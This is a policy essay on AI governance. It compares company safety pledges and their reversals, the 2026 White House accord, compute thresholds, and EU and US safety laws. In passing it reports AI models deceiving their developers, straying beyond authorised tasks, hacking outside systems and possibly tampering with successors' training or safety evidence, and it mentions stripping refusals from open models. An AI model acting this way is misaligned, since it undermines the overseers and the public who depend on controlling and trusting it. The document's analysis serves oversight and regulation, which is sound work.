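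The scores for individual promises are more revealing than the totals. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them attract customers. On protecting model weights, which customers have little way of checking, the average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk listed in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

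In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The index covers the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, but it is only partly a study of compliance, because the reviewers judged each company against their own view of what is adequate. They used 37 indicators in six areas, drawing on evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

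Four companies appear in both studies:

| Company | 2023 commitments met by end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for safety framework, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | C− |

Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade in the index. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company got above a D+. The same three companies lead both studies, but by 2026 their grades were in the C range. A company can meet most of an undemanding commitment and still fall well short of what the reviewers consider safe.

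The grades depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to distrust the exact grades, but they matter less for findings of fact, such as whether a company has published a framework.

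### What scores based on disclosure can miss

Both studies rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, which can make a company look worse than it is. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but not say how, since a detailed description would help a thief. The 11 companies that scored zero for weight security published too little to earn a point, but some of them may be well protected. Others develop few models of their own and have little to protect. Still, at least one company publicly met each of the security indicators, which suggests that the rest could publish more without helping thieves much.

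Scores based on disclosure can also overstate a company's efforts. In the White House study, 14 companies received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce either. A company with no such models could receive four points, Apple's total score, without marking anything. The study also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

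A published policy is also weak evidence of what managers do under pressure. In the July index, OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment. Two months later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The index's reviewers could hardly have known about those warnings. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

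Neither study can show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. Wang and colleagues wanted signatories to publish a report within about six months on what they had changed because of their commitments. Without that kind of evidence, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that voluntary commitments work.

### Promises missed, late and rewritten

The Seoul commitments are the simplest to check, because companies that signed were due to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one. Mistral and Z.ai, which also signed, had not, according to the Future of Life Institute. They were more than a year late and had faced no penalty other than a poor grade.

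Google's case is more ambiguous. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and it had called the March version "experimental". The dispute could not be settled because the two sides had no agreed definition of release.

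The pledges to pause are the most important case. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to halt if a model approached their danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause alone if necessary, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead commits it to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

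The companies' own documents reflect the race between developers, since each company wants to be able to set aside its commitments if a rival rushes. Once every framework allows this, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises.

The companies can reasonably argue that a conditional promise is worth more than an absolute one they would break, and that a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But this means that a voluntary pause depends on what other developers do. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they would support slowing or pausing development if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The institute noted that none of them had specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

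### Restraint that cost something

Companies have also withheld models when no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. It could have sold Mythos widely for about two months before it launched Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, in June.

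Anthropic's decision is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a hacking tool even when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. But restraint was easier than usual in this case. An attack traced to Claude would have hurt Anthropic badly, and the announcement advertised how capable the model was. Anthropic also had time to spare. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A company whose rival is about to release an equally capable model would find it harder to wait.

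Later restrictions were less voluntary, so they provide little evidence of what companies do without government pressure. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI had at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request.

OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its new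 flagship came out a few weeks later than planned.

The episode shows that internal tests can stop a release, and that a company will sometimes accept an embarrassing delay. It is weaker evidence about cases where safety and profit conflict. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that deceives them and strays from its task, so this model's faults would also have hurt sales. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after its agents attacked outside systems. A model that serves its customers well but is dangerous to everyone else, as Mythos might have been, is a harder test of a company's standards.

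Anthropic made its largest sacrifice for safety before it had a model to test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to make the weights more secure and improve its alignment work. Dario Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up about half of the lead. Anthropic accepted the delay around the time it was selling shares to the public, when a company might most want to look fast.

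Anthropic delayed a training run on its own after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The delay reflects well on its managers, but it is no substitute for a commitment. Rivals could not count on it in advance, so it gave them no reason to slow down too. The public learned of it from an essay in which Amodei argued for legislation, and nobody outside the company could require or extend it. A different chief executive, or the same one facing a closer competitor, could decide differently next time.

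### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

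The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

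Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results. The accord is better in some of these respects. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, and the signatories are far fewer and more alike than the 16 that signed in 2023. But each company writes the standards its auditor will check, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards.

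The accord creates no legal duties. Under it, a company that dismissed its auditor in February would only have broken its word to the president. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The signatories already disagree about how far it goes towards solving the problem. Basu reported that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

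### The case for voluntary measures

Speed is the strongest point in favour of voluntary commitments. Six companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three serious federal bills. The act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. Several generations of models could come out in that time, so even people who want a law have good reason to want voluntary commitments in the meantime.

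Companies can also write more detailed rules than a legislature could, because they know their own systems, and they can revise those rules when the evidence changes. Anthropic and OpenAI tried out their own thresholds, learned which tests were informative, and published new versions. But companies can weaken their rules just as easily, and they removed their pause pledges through ordinary revisions.

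The frameworks also served as a trial run for legislation. A few companies began the practice in 2023, and it became a pledge at Seoul and then a legal duty in California. The existing frameworks showed legislators that the duty was workable. But legislation has also influenced the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Some of the apparent success of voluntary commitments may therefore be preparation for binding rules.

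Critics reply that a voluntary commitment binds only those who sign it, and only for as long as they wish. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have not signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese developer. A US law would also have limited reach over a Chinese company that does no business in the United States, so the criticism applies mainly to developers that a government could regulate but has allowed to choose whether to take part. Because a voluntary scheme needs their consent, these developers can also negotiate weaker terms. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that Politico had described the shortened review period in the June executive order as a victory for the industry.

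In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed that order but said that "'just trust the companies' has never been a viable policy". He wanted a mandatory review with the power to block releases. The record supports him on the pause pledges, which companies backed away from when keeping them might have meant losing the AI race. It gives less support to the idea that companies do nothing unless forced, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models even though this put them at some disadvantage. Binding rules don't yet have a comparable record. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mandatory and voluntary policies were both too recent for much evidence on which works better, and the enforcement powers in the EU's AI Act have applied only since August 2026.

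## Which models and companies would be covered

A law has to define whom it binds, unlike a voluntary commitment, which binds whoever signs it. Legislators mostly want to cover only the few developers whose models could do catastrophic harm. Nobody can easily measure a model's potential for harm in advance, so laws use a proxy, such as the computing power used to train the model or the developer's revenue.

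The best stand-in depends on the rule's purpose, as the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, noted in its comments on a draft report by California's working group on frontier models. A rule against discriminatory algorithms may have to reach small start-ups in fields such as healthcare, whereas frontier development involves a few large companies with steady investment. The rest of this section concerns only rules against catastrophic harm.

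### Counting computing power

The usual estimate of training compute needs one refinement for recent models. Many of them use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. Only those active parameters count:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active for any one token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training uses 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a quarter of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Someone who mistakenly counted all 1 trillion parameters would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ and put the model above both thresholds.

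A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which subjects its developer to the AI Act's heavier duties. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

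Computing power has practical advantages over other measures because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against chip purchases and data-centre records. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) therefore recommends using computing power as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, not as the only test of which rules should apply.

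A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and projected that year that about 10 would exceed 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. These figures are estimates because developers often don't publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate training compute.

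Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would be much easier for a small agency to handle. But a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a rival trains a bigger one, so a moving threshold suits rules about new dangers better than rules about known ones.

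### Where the count misleads

The formula describes pretraining, but developers now also use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. If the developer in the example did the same, its total would double to 4.8 × 10²⁵, still below California's threshold. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training to just below it and adding the rest later. Including reinforcement learning also makes the total harder for outsiders to estimate, because they would have to know how many attempts the model made at each task.

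No threshold counts the computing power a model uses when it answers. A model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer, using about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it produces. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long users let them run.

Distillation is a bigger problem. A developer can train a small "student" model on the output of a large one and pass on much of its skill at a fraction of the cost. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens generated by a 200-billion-parameter model takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines also count the computing power used to generate such data, which adds about 4 × 10²³. The sum is still less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

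Training also gets more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

A compute threshold is best at catching the first model to reach a new level of ability, since that model has usually been a large one. It is much worse at catching later models that reach the same level with less compute. A threshold may be enough if the aim is to give defenders time before a new ability spreads, but keeping the ability out of circulation would require something else.

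### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to use a compute threshold to decide which AI models would carry demanding safety duties. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

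An early version of the bill let developers avoid most of its duties for a large model by declaring that it was no more capable than others already known to be safe. Legislators replaced this "limited duty exemption" with a cost threshold, so that the bill covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million.

*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a 2024 commentary, objected that the bill's $100 million cost minimum would raise the compute threshold over time. It cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ FLOP cost $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips. At $70 million, a developer could use 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the bill applied. If the price then halved, it could use 2.9 × 10²⁶. Models outside the law would become more capable as chips got cheaper and training methods improved.

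The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of large systems.

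The first complaint implies that the bill covered too few models, and the second that it covered too many. The second is weak when applied to catastrophic misuse, because a developer releasing a general-purpose model cannot know who will use it. The same model may write shopping lists for one customer and attack code for another. The first complaint is stronger, and distillation and cheaper training have since strengthened it further. But it supports adding another test to the compute threshold, not exempting the largest models.

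### Testing for dangerous abilities

The rules could instead cover models according to what they can do. A capability threshold would cover a small model that is good at hacking and leave out a large one that only translates well. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. A regulator could order a short screening test for every model above a low compute threshold and reserve the full examination for those that score highly, although a distilled model might be trained with too little compute to be screened.

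A law also needs a test that people accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. It noted that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement or even a model's skill with cyber, chemical and biological weapons. The framework would have had CAISI develop these methods later with the companies it would be measuring, which have an obvious interest in where the passing mark is set.

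Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed that a model count as a frontier model if it exceeded the compute threshold or scored high enough on any of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. The benchmarks would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. Developers would have some reason not to hide a model's ability, because they usually want high scores for their marketing. That incentive is weaker for tests of weapons-related skills, where a high score is bad publicity.

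The voluntary US testing scheme already uses a capability threshold, based on the classified hacking tests that the June 2026 executive order calls for. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a published test could show attackers which skills the government fears most and let a developer train its model to score just under the threshold.

A developer planning a training run can estimate its FLOP in an afternoon, but it cannot predict whether the finished model will cross a secret threshold. Nor can it check that the government applies the same threshold to its competitors, which matters if officials might favour some companies. These problems are fairly small under a voluntary scheme, because a developer that dislikes the result can decline the review, but under a binding law a company could face fines for breaking a rule it was not allowed to read. Legislators could reduce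 the problem by keeping the test questions secret but publishing the procedure, and by making duties start only when an agency notifies the developer in writing.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed basing coverage on the developer in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested a threshold based on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. The rules would cover the whole of any company above the threshold, including its unreleased models and small models it had distilled from large ones.

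A rule that covers a whole company addresses several of the dangers better than a threshold for individual models does. Protection against theft depends on the company's security, and the risk of accidents during internal use depends on how its staff supervise their AI agents. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments over whether a new version is a separate model, and it exempts small firms however cheap computing power becomes.

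The main weakness of a rule based on spending is that it will not apply to a low-spending firm of 50 people, even if that firm trains a model that can find software flaws as well as Claude Mythos can. A high spending threshold is therefore reasonable while dangerous abilities are expensive to develop, but becomes less so as they get cheaper. The rule can also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and builds no general-purpose model.

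Revenue is a cruder measure of a company. It shows who can afford to comply, but a company can train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Current American laws use computing power to decide whether a developer is covered, and revenue mainly to decide how much it has to do.

### Tiers in current laws and bills

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adds a revenue threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) set the revenue threshold at $100 million a year in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and by September it had risen to $500 million. Developers above both thresholds have to publish and follow a safety framework. Those that reach only the compute threshold have to provide a short transparency report, an approach the committee called "very light-touch".

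New York started with a different test from California's but ended up with nearly the same coverage. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, which would have closed part of the gap described above. The amendments agreed when the governor signed the act replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the Great American AI Act, the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, largely followed the state laws' definitions.

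| Law or bill | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | No company test |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | No company test |
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year |
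| FRONTIER Act, July text | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developers, each with more duties than the one below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, also needs a safety framework and a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, above the figures in the table, must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate. These figures may change, since Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text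 to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

The three tiers fix a flaw in the earlier draft, which used revenue alone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, called the flaw the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever. His company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth about $32 billion but had almost no revenue. Such a company now falls into the lowest tier as soon as it crosses the compute threshold. The commentary estimated that the top tier contains five companies.

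A developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier. King, who supports the bill, pointed out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still avoid the strictest duties. Without $50 million in revenue, it would not even count as "large" and would not need a safety framework. King would require developers to pass only one of the tests. That would cover the research company, but it would also put a telephone company with $5 billion in revenue into the top tier for training a single frontier model. Using only the spending test would avoid both results.

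Another defect of the compute threshold is that officials can only raise it. The July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan requires the under secretary in charge to review the figure at least every two years and to consider advances in training methods and chips. More efficient training means that a dangerous model needs fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Both King and *Congress moves at tech pace* support letting officials lower it. Raising it also makes sense in some cases, for example if 10²⁶ FLOP becomes ordinary for training and tests show that most models above it are harmless, so the sensible amendment is to allow both.

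None of this really answers Newsom's complaint that small models can be dangerous. SB 53 has the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed, and the main change is that its duties are lighter. A badly placed threshold does less damage when crossing it means publishing a report, but the choice of threshold matters much more if crossing it can delay a release. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have made such delays possible using a compute threshold alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before selling them.

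### Open-weight models and small developers

The price of computing power keeps most small developers from being covered. Clark estimated in 2024 that crossing the American threshold cost about $70 million in chip time alone, but the same calculation gives $7 million for the EU's threshold. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and the AI Act has no revenue test that would exempt it. The Commission's power to raise the threshold therefore matters more to small companies in Europe than a similar power does in the United States.

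Under the AI Act, developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from several of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act make no exception for open weights. In a document on the earlier federal draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said that concentrating transparency duties at the frontier would exempt open-source developers and start-ups, but that is true only of those whose models are below the threshold. A developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model would have the same duties as one that sells access to it, which makes sense because it cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

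The FRONTIER Act also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that had already been selling access to the model would have to publish a new transparency report before or when it released the weights.

Rules for people who modify someone else's model are harder to write. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for altered copies unless the person altering them used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Open-weight developers objected that they could not control what strangers did with their models. The European Commission's guidelines make someone who modifies a model responsible for the result if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute, which is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model in the example. Removing a model's refusals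 is the most dangerous change someone can make to an open model, but it takes far less compute than that, so the person who does it will usually have no duty under either rule.

Read literally, the American wording is too broad. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add the computing power of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning a developer applies to an existing model. A student who spends $50 fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model could therefore count as a frontier developer, because the total would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators almost certainly did not intend that. The simplest correction would be to count only the operations a developer and its affiliates performed themselves, plus those used to produce any training data they took from a larger model.

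## What developers would have to show

A safety law has to specify what evidence of safety the developers it covers must produce. The most detailed current specification is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted for the Commission. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Those that do not sign it, such as Meta, have to satisfy the Commission by other means. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some of the same documents but leave much more of the content to the developer.

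### From naming the risks to publishing the result

Under the Code, a developer starts by listing the serious risks its model could create. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer then writes scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

Next, the developer decides how much risk it will accept. For each risk it is required to cover, it defines tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier calls for. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must estimate when one of its models will reach it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they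 will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that developers choose the level themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust it to suit a particular release. They can still revise the whole framework, but they must record what they changed and why.

The developer then measures the model, mostly by testing its abilities and behaviour, and combines the results with outside information such as past incidents. From these it estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or just a word such as "moderate".

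The safeguards have to withstand people trying to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering the model's answers, training it to refuse, and giving access to vetted users first. To protect against theft, the developer has to name the attackers it is defending against, which must include outside groups without state backing. The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download is exempt from the security rules.

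The developer now estimates the remaining risk and adds a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and safeguards can fail. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a billion-euro cyberattack, and the developer's limit is 0.3 points. The model passes if safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, which leaves 0.2 points, but fails if they stop only eight, which leaves 0.4. A developer whose tests suggest nine in ten therefore needs to be fairly sure of that figure or have a wider margin below the limit.

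If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer may not develop, sell or use the model further until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If the risk is acceptable, the developer explains its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The report must include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It is due by the time the model reaches the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Developers also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

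### Where California and New York ask for less

SB 53 covers many of the same steps, but it mostly requires a large developer to describe how it handles them. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires the developer to explain how it defines dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews them when deciding whether to release a model. It does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable, or the developer to hold the model back if it isn't. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

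New York's RAISE Act now requires almost the same framework and reports as California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, whereas California gave no such general power to the agency overseeing its law. New York could therefore make the required contents more precise without a new statute.

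The state laws are stronger than the Code in one respect, public disclosure. A large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new frontier model, as well as its whole framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The Code requires public summaries only where they are necessary for assessing or reducing risk. The public may therefore get less information under the Code, even though Europe's regulator gets much more than California's.

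### The risks most proposals name

Most proposals for pre-release rules focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. Laws define these risks differently, and a small difference in wording can exclude an important case.

The Code's cyberattack category covers models that help people carry out large, sophisticated attacks. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal closely directs seems to fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. That is a serious gap, since Claude Mythos and similar models are useful to attackers whether or not anyone supervises them.

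The main concern with biological and chemical weapons is that few people know how to make them, and a model could supply the missing expertise. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It excludes information already available from a source other than an AI model. This exception is sensible for textbook facts, but a model can also add danger by choosing among public facts and correcting a user's mistakes.

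Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets two weapons thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The policy gives undergraduate science degrees as an example of a basic background. A model crosses the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace experts so rare that there may be only hundreds of them. Both thresholds describe a kind of attacker and an outcome, which is more useful than a test score alone, but someone still has to decide how much help is "significant".

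Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned about models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because such a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence of its own safety. Because no attacker is involved, the developer has to provide evidence about how the model tends to behave, as well as what it can do.

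Automated AI research could bring on the other risks sooner, though it harms nobody by itself. The Code treats it as a source of risk, not as one of the four risks that developers must assess, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. If capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year, counting both larger training runs and better methods, doubling the speed would mean two years of growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). A developer would find it hard to measure such a change while it was happening. In February 2026, Anthropic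 concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

### The safety case

A safety case is meant to explain why the evidence shows that a system is safe, which a long report can fail to do even when it contains plenty of evidence. It sets out a claim, the smaller claims that support it, the evidence for each, and the assumptions behind them. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases.

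Here is a skeleton for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** releasing the model will not make a mass-casualty attack by a small group significantly more likely | The two sub-claims below | The group can use the model only through the developer's service |
| **Sub-claim 1:** the model cannot do this: it cannot give such a group decisive help | Low scores on laboratory planning; novices with the model do no better than novices with a search engine | The testers brought out the model's full ability |
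| **Sub-claim 2:** safeguards stop it if it can | Outside experts fail to get past the filters; monitors catch and block suspicious accounts | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers |

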